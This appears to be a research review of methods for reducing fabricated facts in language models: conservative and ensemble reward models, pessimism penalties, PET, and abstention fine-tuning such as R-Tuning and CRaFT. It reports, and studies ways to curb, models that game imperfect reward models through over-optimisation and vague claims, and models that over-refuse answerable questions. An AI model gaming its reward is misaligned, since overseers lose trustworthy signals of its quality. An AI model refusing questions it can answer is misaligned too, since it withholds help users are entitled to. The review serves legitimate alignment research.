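Kang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, using the prompts "Write a biography for [name]" and, for films and books, "What is the premise of [title]?" Every model they trained started from Llama 2 7B. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, with about 105,000 examples for biographies and 10,000 for plots. Then they continued with PPO, using either the conservative reward model or a "standard" one trained on answers that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written to the same prompts. The two PPO runs were otherwise the same.

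The truth labels came from FActScore, an automated checker that Min and colleagues published in 2023. It uses a language model, here GPT-3.5, to split an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim. It then looks up relevant text and checks whether it supports each fact. The share of supported facts is the answer's factual precision. Kang and colleagues assigned a reward of +2 to each supported fact and −3 to each unsupported one, and used 10,000 labelled answers to train each reward model on each task.

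The reward model uses the same two-stage design. One network splits the answer into facts, another predicts whether each fact is true, and the total score is calculated from those predictions. The score therefore measures how much better one answer is than another, unlike the score from a reward model trained on comparisons. The reward model is also much cheaper to run than the checker. Kang and colleagues considered FActScore too slow and expensive to call throughout reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes the same problem and proposes a way to check facts during training.

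The researchers first compared the reward models' predictions with the true rewards, using answers from the fine-tuned Llama model that neither reward model had seen. As the subjects became less familiar, the standard reward model vastly overestimated the reward, but the conservative one did not. The table shows the average factual precision of the language models' answers to new prompts.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning only | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, conservative reward model |
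|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Film and book plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

A model can raise its precision just by generating fewer claims, so the number of true facts also matters. The model trained with the conservative reward model generated at least as many true facts as the supervised model, and about as many as the one trained with the standard reward model. It generated fewer false facts than either at every level of familiarity. If the two PPO models generated equal numbers of true facts, the precision figures imply that the conservative reward model cut false facts by roughly 70% for plots and over a third for biographies, compared with the standard one.

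One test prompt asked for the premise of "Sam and Friends", an early television puppet show by Jim Henson. The supervised model described Sam as a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets. The show was not a series of films, but this answer correctly mentions puppets and leaves out the false details about a dog and a boy. For the film "The Whales of August", which is somewhat more familiar, the supervised model named a town, two characters and the actresses who played them, and got some of these details wrong. The other model wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

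Neither reply includes "I don't know". The reward gives points for claims, so a vague claim that is probably true earns more than declining to answer. Someone who asks about "Sam and Friends" gets useful information but no warning that the model has little knowledge of the show.

The answers were also short, although Kang and colleagues describe the tasks as long-form generation. The supervised training targets were only the first sentences of Wikipedia articles, and the published example answers are single sentences. Keeping the number of true facts steady may be harder in an answer of several paragraphs, where there are many points at which the model could add another detail or leave it out. Since FActScore supplied both the training labels and the final grades, a false claim that it tends to mark as true would have been rewarded in training and then counted as a true fact in the results.

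### Caution or better-matched data?

The two reward models differ in their training data as well as their caution. The conservative one was trained on Llama 2's answers, which closely resemble the answers it later scored, while the standard one was trained on GPT-3.5's, which cover different details and contain different mistakes. Reward models often score answers more accurately when they resemble the training data, so this similarity alone might explain part of the gain. The test of overestimation has the same problem because it used answers from the fine-tuned Llama model.

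Matched data also help in other settings, where caution isn't offered as the reason. *Chasing the Tail* describes training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base on medical questions, with a reward model built from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the reward model had learned from Qwen's own answers, the trained Qwen model won 26.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 and scored 0.304 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. It won 22.4% and scored 0.280 when the reward model had learned from the answers of Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exact mechanism that Kang and colleagues describe can't explain this difference, because the reward model and the language model did not share a base. However, two models of the same size may still have many of the same gaps in knowledge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* also reports better results when the reward model learns from samples of the model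 it will train.

Training data that match a model's own answers don't always work best. *InCo-DPO* (2025) studied DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. A version of Mistral 7B with only supervised fine-tuning improved more from pairs written by a far stronger Qwen model than from its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already had more training, did better with their own pairs. These experiments measured general answer quality, so they are weak evidence of how much the match mattered for Kang and colleagues' biographies.

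A difference in style alone is a less likely explanation because both reward models score separate facts. The length and phrasing of the full answers should therefore matter less than they would for a model that scores whole texts. But the selection of facts still differs, and GPT-3.5's answers probably contained a larger share of true facts, including familiar ones. This could have made the standard reward model give higher scores in general.

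To separate caution from matching, researchers would need two more reward models:

| Source of the training answers | Unfamiliar claims mostly false | Unfamiliar claims often true |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's own | Conservative reward model | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5's | Not tested | Standard reward model |

For the upper right cell, they could take Llama 2's answers and remove false unfamiliar claims until the true ones make up as large a share as in GPT-3.5's answers. For the lower left, they could take GPT-3.5's answers and remove most of the true claims that Llama 2 doesn't know. They would also have to keep the number of examples and the share of true familiar claims the same in all four cells. Both reward models in the left column should lead to fewer false facts if caution produces the gain, and both in the top row should do so if matching produces it.

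It is still unknown how much of the drop in false facts comes from the direction of the reward model's errors. Kang and colleagues came close to testing this when they changed only the labels on unfamiliar short answers, but they did not train language models with those reward models.

The distinction may not matter much to a developer who can sample and label the model's own answers, because the recipe provides both benefits. It matters more to someone who has only an existing dataset and wants to know whether relabelling or filtering it would be enough.

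### Outside the two tasks

Each model in these experiments learned only one task, either writing biographies or summarising plots. Kang and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest extending the method to general prompts. They did not test whether the training harmed other abilities, such as following instructions or writing code, or whether people found the more cautious answers helpful. Their Mistral 7B experiments did not cover biographies or plot summaries, and no one seems to have published a replication of the results on these two tasks.

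Later work gives some reason to check for side effects. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested its own factuality reward on instruction following, maths and code and found no loss. It also reports that continuous rewards made models more factual but lowered the quality of their answers. Kang and colleagues' reward, a sum of points over many claims, is closer to a continuous reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that a model can score well on precision and detail with true statements that don't answer the question. A reward of +2 for every true fact allows this because it doesn't measure relevance.

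The reward model may also become less reliable during reinforcement learning, because it was trained on answers the language model gave beforehand and PPO changes those answers. Kang and colleagues checked for overestimation only on answers from before PPO. They used a fairly strong KL penalty, but in a longer run with a weaker one, the language model might learn to make false claims that the reward model overrates. A developer could guard against this by sampling and labelling new answers partway through the run.

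*On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback* (2024) makes a different criticism of the method, that PPO receives only a total score for the whole answer even though the reward model judges each fact. If a biography has four true claims and one false one, the total of 5 points doesn't show which claim was false, so the model has to learn that from many other answers. The paper proposes giving feedback on the separate parts of an answer, again using samples from the model being trained.

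*LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection* (2025) starts from Goldberg's point that the right behaviour depends on what the model knows. It also trains Llama 2 to write biographies in which the number of claims depends on how much the model knows about the person. The developer sets a target accuracy, and changing it changes how the trained model behaves. The +2 and −3 in Kang and colleagues' reward have a similar role, setting the same 60% threshold for including a claim as for answering a quiz question. A developer who wanted fewer errors could raise the penalty.

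## Can a reward model's own uncertainty supply the caution?

Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model learns caution from thousands of answers labelled by a fact-checker. Other researchers try to do without truth labels. They estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each answer and lower the score to match, a method called pessimism. If the reward model were uncertain about "15 June", that answer would lose points without anyone looking up Kalai's birthday. Researchers developed these methods for a wider problem than hallucination, which is that training against a reward model can raise the score while making the answers worse.

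### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model predicts people's judgements imperfectly, and the harder a developer optimises a language model against it, the more the answers score well because of the reward model's errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime where raising the learned reward lowers the true reward.

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. This "gold" model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score, which rose at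 first and later fell. With PPO it followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, and a and b are fitted constants. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early: at a given distance from the start, it did not improve the gold score.

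The same rise and fall appeared in best-of-n selection, where an unchanged language model writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks the one to return. Methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, also over-optimise, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

### Several reward models instead of one

Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because the program can't try an action to check whether its estimate is right. The usual remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound:

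cautious score = estimated score − λ × uncertainty

An action that appears often in the record keeps most of its score, while a rare one needs a much higher estimate to rank first. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

An ordinary reward model gives no measure of uncertainty. The most common solution is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

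- the mean of all the scores
- the minimum, which is safe as long as at least one reward model does not overrate the answer
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

The mean is not a cautious rule, since one reward model that badly overrates an answer can still pull it up.

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' set-up with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They also ran the experiments with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among raters. In best-of-n selection with flipped labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Averaging the models' scores still led to over-optimisation, but the other two rules did not. With PPO, those two rules prevented over-optimisation when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward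 model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, and turned each copy into five reward models. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on data like their training data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

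This diversity improved best-of-n selection of summaries of Reddit posts. Summaries chosen by ensembles from different pretraining runs beat the starting model's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. The cautious rules had no consistent advantage over the mean, and taking the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives.

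Ensembles did not help when all their reward models made the same mistake. After training for helpfulness, about half of the replies contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human-rated data. Training on summarization doubled the length of the model's summaries. Every reward model in the ensemble favoured these changes, so disagreement between them could not reveal the problem.

### One formula behind the three rules

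Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They start with a reward model that gives a probability distribution p over the possible scores r of an answer. An imaginary opponent may replace p with a gloomier distribution Q, but pays a price that grows with the KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

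effective reward = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) }

The constant β sets the price. To find the minimum, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)], and let Q* be the distribution p with each score reweighted by exp(−r/β)/Z, which shifts probability towards low scores. Then, from the definition of the KL divergence,

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) = β KL(Q‖Q*) − β log Z

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The opponent's best choice is therefore Q*, and

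effective reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

As β grows, the effective reward approaches the mean score, because the penalty for any change to p becomes too large. As β shrinks to zero, it approaches the minimum score. If the scores are Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2β). This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

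For example, suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 0.6, and the variance is 0.71 if we divide the sum of squared deviations by nine, as Hahami and colleagues do.

| β | Weight of the two low scores in Q* | Exact effective reward | Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | −0.84 | −2.96 |

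At β = 1, the opponent raises the weight of the low scores from 20% to 65%, which lowers the expected score to −0.298. Adding the penalty of 0.474 gives a total of about 0.18.

At β = 0.1, the approximation is far below the lowest of the ten models' scores, which can reverse a ranking. An answer that all ten models score −1 has no variance, so its approximate score stays at −1 and it ranks above an answer that eight of them scored highly. The exact formula ranks the two correctly. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula when β is small. But the approximation is also unreliable with few models. With five, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

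The derivation leaves the value of β open. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the strength of the KL penalty for simplicity, but say the two could differ. In one of Coste and colleagues' PPO comparisons, λ was 0.1 and the KL penalty was 0.01. With β equal to that penalty, the formula would give a λ of 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that choosing λ freely may compensate for variances that don't match the reward models' real errors. They report no experiments that could settle which value works better.

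Probability theory by itself doesn't require pessimism either. The same paper derives an optimistic version, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], by treating the choice of an answer as Bayesian inference. In the example with β = 1, this version gives 0.81, so disagreement raises the reward above the mean. The argument for the pessimistic version is that training selects for answers that the reward model overrates, so high scores are less trustworthy than they would be for answers picked at random.

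In *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), Zhang, Ton and colleagues object that penalising every answer separately is too pessimistic. If one reward model scores two answers 2 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 2, the minimum rule gives each answer 0. Yet a language model that produces both equally often earns an average of 1 under either reward model. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the plausible reward function that is worst for the language model's answers as a whole. They also avoid training an ensemble by estimating uncertainty from the last layer of one reward model. This estimate grows as an answer's internal representation becomes less like those in the training data.

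### Lowering the scores of the winning answers

A developer can also build pessimism into the reward model itself. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, propose a method called PET, for pessimistic reward fine-tuning. It starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps:

1. Sample 64 answers to a question from the supervised model, and take the one that the reward model scores highest.
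2. Adjust the reward model to reduce

(score of the winning answer − score of a reference answer) + c × (prediction error on the human preference data)

The reference answer is another sample from the supervised model, drawn with less randomness. The first part of the sum lowers scores that a language model could exploit. The second part limits this, because lowering a score that the preference data support increases the prediction error. The constant c, set to 10 in the experiments, determines the balance between the two parts. PET needs no separate estimate of uncertainty because it lowers high scores that the data do not support.

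In the main experiment, models with a billion parameters summarised Reddit posts. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged how often their summaries were better than human-written ones.

| Reward model used in PPO | Win rate with a KL penalty | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| After PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, while training on the PET version worked well. The PET-trained model moved much further from its starting point than the model trained in the usual way (a KL divergence of 114 compared with 9.2), so a large change is not necessarily harmful. But it gained only 0.6 points over ordinary training with a KL penalty. PET helped more in best-of-n selection from 64 answers, where it raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%.

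In a second task, models continued film reviews and received higher rewards for a positive tone. PET scored 98.3%, and DPO, the next best method, scored 95.0%. The model that graded the tone had also supplied the preference labels, so its grade was the true objective rather than a proxy. Neither task measured whether the text was factually accurate.

PET would probably do little to stop a language model from inventing a date for Kalai's birthday. If the supervised model never declines to answer, both the winning answer and the reference answer are invented dates. Lowering the score of one relative to the other does not train the language model to say "I don't know".

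### Penalising unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied pessimism to best-of-n selection and graded the selected answers for correctness. They measured uncertainty by how unusual an answer is to the reward model. To do this, they trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal state on typical answers from the language model. The network is less accurate on unusual answers, so its error can serve as the penalty.

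Yu and colleagues trained the network on answers to grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), then tested it on new problems of the same kind, harder maths (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table shows how often the system chose a correct answer from 512 generated by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Method of selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
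| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The reward model alone did better with fewer answers to choose from, peaking at 79.3% on GSM8K and 17.3% on BIG-Bench Hard. Its decline with more answers is a clear case of over-optimisation, and the penalty prevented most of it. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that picking a typical answer worked better than trusting the score.

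Two examples show that the penalty responds partly to format. In a laundry problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000. The solution lacked the required marker before the final number, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct solution with the marker from 976th to first. The penalty helped in both cases, but it would also have lowered the score of a correct solution in an unusual format.

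This is a serious weakness for questions of fact. "15 June" looks like any other answer to a birthday question, so the penalty would probably be small. If the language model rarely declines, "I don't know" is the unusual answer, and the penalty could make the system less likely to choose it. Training the network on examples that include well-judged abstentions might prevent this, but someone would first have to decide which questions the model should decline.

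### Would ten reward models disagree about a birthday?

Pessimism can reduce fabrication only if the reward models are uncertain about the facts that the language model makes up. This is difficult for ensembles that share a base model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for instance, uses an ensemble of ten output layers on one frozen copy of Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model. If that copy never stored Kalai's birthday, none of the ten can recognise a wrong date.

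The reward models might still disagree by chance, but Kang and colleagues found that reward models give unfamiliar answers default scores, which suggests otherwise. Ten models with the same base and labels should learn much the same default. If raters generally preferred a specific date to "I don't know", all ten might score "15 June" at 1. The variance would then be zero, and the mean, minimum and effective reward would all be 1.

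Kang and colleagues' recipe makes use of such a shared gap in knowledge, but only with truth labels. Without them, the gap goes unnoticed. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, call it "shared ignorance" when the language model and the reward model both lack the knowledge they need. They look for it where the two models strongly disagree and ask people to check those answers. This search would miss an invented date that both models rate as plausible.

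Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measured how well disagreement among reward models tracks their error. They fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained model to judge summaries, using labels from another model so that they knew the correct probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. Choosing the examples with the most disagreement for people to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that the reward models were too similar because they started from the same pretrained model.

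*RewardUQ* (2026) compares newer ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. The model's size and starting point mattered most, and starting from a model already tuned to judge answers worked better than starting from a generic pretrained one. The comparison measures the reward models' accuracy and calibration on preference data. It doesn't test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to more truthful language models.

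The most direct evidence on factuality comes from a third task in Eisenstein and colleagues' study. The reward models predicted whether a source document supported a summary, and the researchers trained a language model to write summaries that scored well. Ensembles improved only slightly on single reward models, and using members from separate pretraining runs made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues think this is because the language model could score well with all the reward models by writing very little. The summaries quickly became shorter, and fewer of them contained numbers. This left fewer opportunities for error but also removed correct details. Unlike answering a question about a birthday, the task didn't require the model to recall facts, because they were in the document.

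Most other results in this line of work concern general quality, as judged by a larger model. A gold reward model that can't distinguish a real birthday from an invented one would not detect any change in fabrication. No one seems to have trained a language model with an uncertainty penalty and then counted its invented facts and over-refusals on questions it had to answer from memory.

Ensembles from separate pretraining runs would be the most promising ones to test. Eisenstein and colleagues used a different sample of text for each run, so a rare fact could be present in one and missing from the others. Suppose one of ten reward models has stored Kalai's birthday and scores "15 June" at −1, while the other nine score it at 1. The mean is still 0.8, but the minimum is −1. The minimum rule would penalize the invented date, but it would also give the right answer a low score if a single reward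 model had stored a wrong date. It would not help with facts that all ten runs had missed, and the developer would have to pay for ten pretraining runs.

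## What happens when a model is taught by example to say it does not know?

Inconsistent answers are a sign that a language model is uncertain, and checking for them takes less compute than ten pretraining runs. If the model gives a different date each time someone asks for Kalai's birthday, it probably hasn't stored the right one. Researchers call this kind of check knowledge probing. Kang and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues used versions of it to decide which training questions to relabel "I don't know". Fine-tuning on such labels reduces errors, but the model often also declines questions it could have answered.

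### 256 attempts at one question

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, use a thorough version of the procedure as a baseline for their own method, which rewards declining over a wrong answer:

1. Ask the model each training question 256 times, with some randomness in the sampling.
2. Compare each reply with the correct answer.
3. If all 256 replies are wrong, change the training answer to "I don't know". Otherwise, keep the correct answer.
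4. Fine-tune the model on the relabelled data.

This rule is lenient because one correct answer in 256 attempts is enough to keep a question from being relabelled. If a model has probability p of being right on each attempt, all 256 fail with probability (1 − p)²⁵⁶. A model that guessed Kalai's birthday at random from 365 dates would be right at least once about half the time, and the question would then keep its date as the answer. The table gives the chance that a question is relabelled under this rule and under two rules from earlier studies.

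| Rule for relabelling | Model right 1% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 256 attempts wrong | 8% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| A single attempt wrong | 99% | 50% | 10% |
| At least one of ten attempts wrong | almost 100% | 99.9% | 65% |

### Earlier versions

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) is the only attempt to teach this by example. Its main version keeps the correct answer to every training question and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model got the question right, so it doesn't teach the model to decline. This preserves the information in the training data, but it also trains the model to state facts it did not already know, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful. A variant called R-Tuning-R replaces the answer with one of 16 expressions of ignorance, such as "It is not known". Wei and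 colleagues call their baseline R-Tuning, but it is closer to this variant.

Another variant needs no correct answers to do the probing. It asks each question ten times and calculates the entropy of the replies:

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of replies that give answer a. The entropy u is ln 10, or about 2.3, for ten different dates and 0 for ten identical ones. The half of the questions with the highest entropy are labelled "I am unsure". A model that gave the same wrong date ten times would therefore learn to say it was sure.

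Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used the strictest rule in the table. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat each TriviaQA question ten times and counted the question as known only if all ten replies were right. For known questions, the training answer was one of the model's own correct replies. For the rest, it was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.

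Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, turned the results of probing into preference data, a method they call reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). The preferred reply depends on how the model did:

- If every attempt was right, a correct answer beats a refusal.
- If some attempts were right, a correct answer beats a wrong one.
- If no attempt was right, a refusal beats a wrong answer.

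A reward model learns from these pairs and then guides training with PPO. Because the pairs for partly known questions contain no refusals, they don't directly teach the language model to decline such questions.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a form of probing that Meta used in training Llama 3. The model generated a factual question about a snippet of training data, answered it several times, and graded its own answers against the snippet for correctness and informativeness. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the model generated a refusal, which was used as the training example. The stated aim was to get the model to "know what it knows" rather than to teach it new facts.

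### How many correct answers does it cost?

R-Tuning's own results show a considerable loss of correct answers. On MMLU, LLaMA-13B trained with R-Tuning-R answered 42.5% of the questions and got 57.5% of those right. It therefore answered 24% of all questions correctly, compared with 41% for the pretrained model. The smaller LLaMA-7B answered less than 10% of the questions, but this is harder to criticise because its pretrained accuracy of 27% was barely better than guessing among four options.

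In Cheng and colleagues' test, the original model knew the answers to 45.05% of the questions by their strict rule. After fine-tuning, it declined 19.24% of all questions despite knowing the answer, which is 43% of the ones it knew. This probably undercounts over-refusals, because a question that the model gets right nine times out of ten counts as unknown, and declining it therefore counts as correct. The corresponding share of all questions was 10.78% for the much larger Llama 2 70B Chat, although that model also knew more of the answers.

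Wei and colleagues trained on one set of factual questions, CRAG, and tested on four sets. The table shows the average results before and after their version of R-Tuning.

| Model and setting | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from memory | 61.4% → 11.3% | 22.7% → 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from memory | 53.1% → 33.5% | 32.1% → 19.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with retrieved documents | 46.5% → 35.6% | 38.6% → 37.7% |
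| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with retrieved documents | 54.1% → 48.8% | 37.7% → 40.1% |

When answering from memory, the Qwen model avoided nearly four errors for each correct answer it lost. It was also somewhat selective. Of the questions it still answered, it got 46% right, compared with 27% before. With retrieved documents, the method lost few or no correct answers but also prevented fewer errors.

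The developers of a rival method ran these tests, using their own version of R-Tuning. But their main finding agrees with Zhang and colleagues' figures. Their version also relabels only questions that the model almost never gets right, which should have made over-refusal less likely.

The most extreme result comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A model trained with R-Tuning on factual questions declined 91.3% of the problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Over-refusal doesn't explain the whole drop, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, without "I don't know" labels, reduced accuracy to 16.3% even though that model declined nothing. Both models had learned from answers alone, which probably taught them to skip the working that maths problems need. The model trained with R-Tuning may therefore have declined many problems that it could no longer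 solve.

A third model learned from its own written reasoning, which ended either in the correct answer or in "I don't know". It kept 79.5% accuracy on GSM8K and declined only 0.9% of the problems. But the same method reduced the Qwen model's wrong answers on factual questions only to 48.4%, while R-Tuning reduced them to 11.3%.

Ordinary fine-tuning also accounts for part of the loss of correct answers in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024). Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on relabelled TriviaQA questions reduced its correct answers from 66.8% to 45.4%. Fine-tuning it on the original answers reduced them to 55.0%, a fall about half as large.

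### Labels that go out of date

Zhu and colleagues propose two causes of over-refusal. One is that the labels reflect what the model knew before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what it can answer. If a question becomes answerable during training while its label is still "I don't know", the model learns to decline a question it could answer.

R-Tuning's results on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, fit this account. Pretrained LLaMA-7B answered 37.8% correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 63.7%, presumably in part by teaching the model to present facts it had already stored. The R-Tuning-R model answered 37.9% of all questions correctly, almost no improvement over the pretrained model, because its labels came from the pretrained model, which had failed many questions it could have learned to answer.

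To measure the change directly, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a trial copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions the model already answered well, then probed it again. The probability of the correct letter rose on up to 69% of the MMLU questions where it had started below 50%. That figure overstates the problem because it includes even tiny rises. On TriviaQA, they scored each question by the share of ten replies that were correct, and between 12% and 23% of the low-scoring questions improved.

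The proposed fix, CRaFT, uses the trial run to filter the data. It discards low-scoring questions whose scores rise during the trial, so that the model doesn't learn to decline them. This requires an extra training run and a second round of probing, and the trial only approximates the real run.

When Wei and colleagues used probing results to adjust their own reward, the average score (correct answers minus wrong ones) fell from 25.6 to 23.2 points. They also suspect that outdated labels were to blame, but they did not test whether newer labels would have helped. Reinforcement learning can avoid outdated labels by checking each new answer against the answer key. RLKF doesn't fully avoid them, because its reward model learns from probing done before PPO begins.

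### Similar questions with opposite labels

The other cause that Zhu and colleagues propose is the cut-off between known and unknown. Two questions may produce almost the same internal state in the model, yet the one just above the cut-off keeps its answer and the one just below is relabelled "I don't know". The model can't easily learn a rule that separates them, so it may decline both. Zhu and colleagues found many such pairs in relabelled data, some with a cosine similarity above 0.97 between their internal representations, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

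CRaFT reduces these conflicts by also measuring how certain the model is. For short answers, certainty is the average similarity between the ten replies. CRaFT keeps the known questions with the most certain replies and the unknown questions with the least certain ones, and leaves out the rest. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Test | Before training (correct / wrong) | Plain relabelling (correct / wrong) | CRaFT (correct / wrong) |
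|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |

CRaFT was meant to reduce over-refusal, but it gave fewer correct answers than plain relabelling in seven of the eight comparisons across two models and four tests. Zhu and colleagues judge it better because it made fewer errors. Their score works out to

score = c − w × (c₀ / w₀)

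where c and w are the percentages of correct and wrong answers after training, and c₀ and w₀ are the percentages before. A model that declines questions at random scores zero. On MMLU, each error costs about two correct answers, and CRaFT scores 34.0 against 20.4 for plain relabelling. If an error cancelled only one correct answer, the scores would be 43.7 and 42.3, which is nearly a tie. On TriviaQA, both trained models would then score slightly below the untrained one. So whether CRaFT is an improvement depends on how much worse an error is than a refusal.

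A model's certainty also can't identify every error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of wrong answer. A model may invent a birthplace for an obscure person it has learned little about. Or it may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong link between the two names. The second kind of error uses much the same internal process as correct recall. To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

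They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 errors of the first kind, relabelled with refusals, and 1,000 correct answers. On new questions, the model declined to answer 82% of those where it would have made the first kind of error, but only 28% where it would have made the second. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly before. Training on the second kind of error instead raised the refusal rate for those errors only to 33%.

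CRaFT leaves confident errors out of its refusal examples, which makes the data more consistent but gives the model no practice in declining the questions that produce them. These errors matter in ordinary use because they are more common for well-known subjects. They made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects in Cheang and colleagues' data and 1% of answers about the least popular.

### A phrase that is easy to learn

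Each correct answer may appear only once in the training data, while "I don't know" appears thousands of times. A model can therefore reduce its training loss quickly by making that phrase more probable after every question. Learning when to use it is harder. A high share of refusals in the data can make this problem worse. In Zhu and colleagues' refusal training, four out of five examples were refusals, and Cheng and colleagues found that models declined more often as the share of refusals grew.

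The labels must also match the model. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on labels made for a Baichuan model, it answered 8.85% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.57% when trained on its own labels. The Baichuan labels also contained more refusals, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the extra refusals.

One possible fix is to vary the wording of the refusals. Zhang and colleagues used 16 expressions and Cheang and colleagues used ten templates, but both still found that models refused many answerable questions. Neither compared varied wording with a single phrase on the same labels, so it isn't clear how much the variety helped.

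Preference training addresses the problem more directly because it can include examples that rank a correct answer above a refusal. Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on half of their data and then used DPO on pairs from the other half. Correct answers rose from 28.57% to 39.30% of all questions, while correct refusals fell from 46.19% to 38.59%. Together, they rose from 74.75% to 77.89%.

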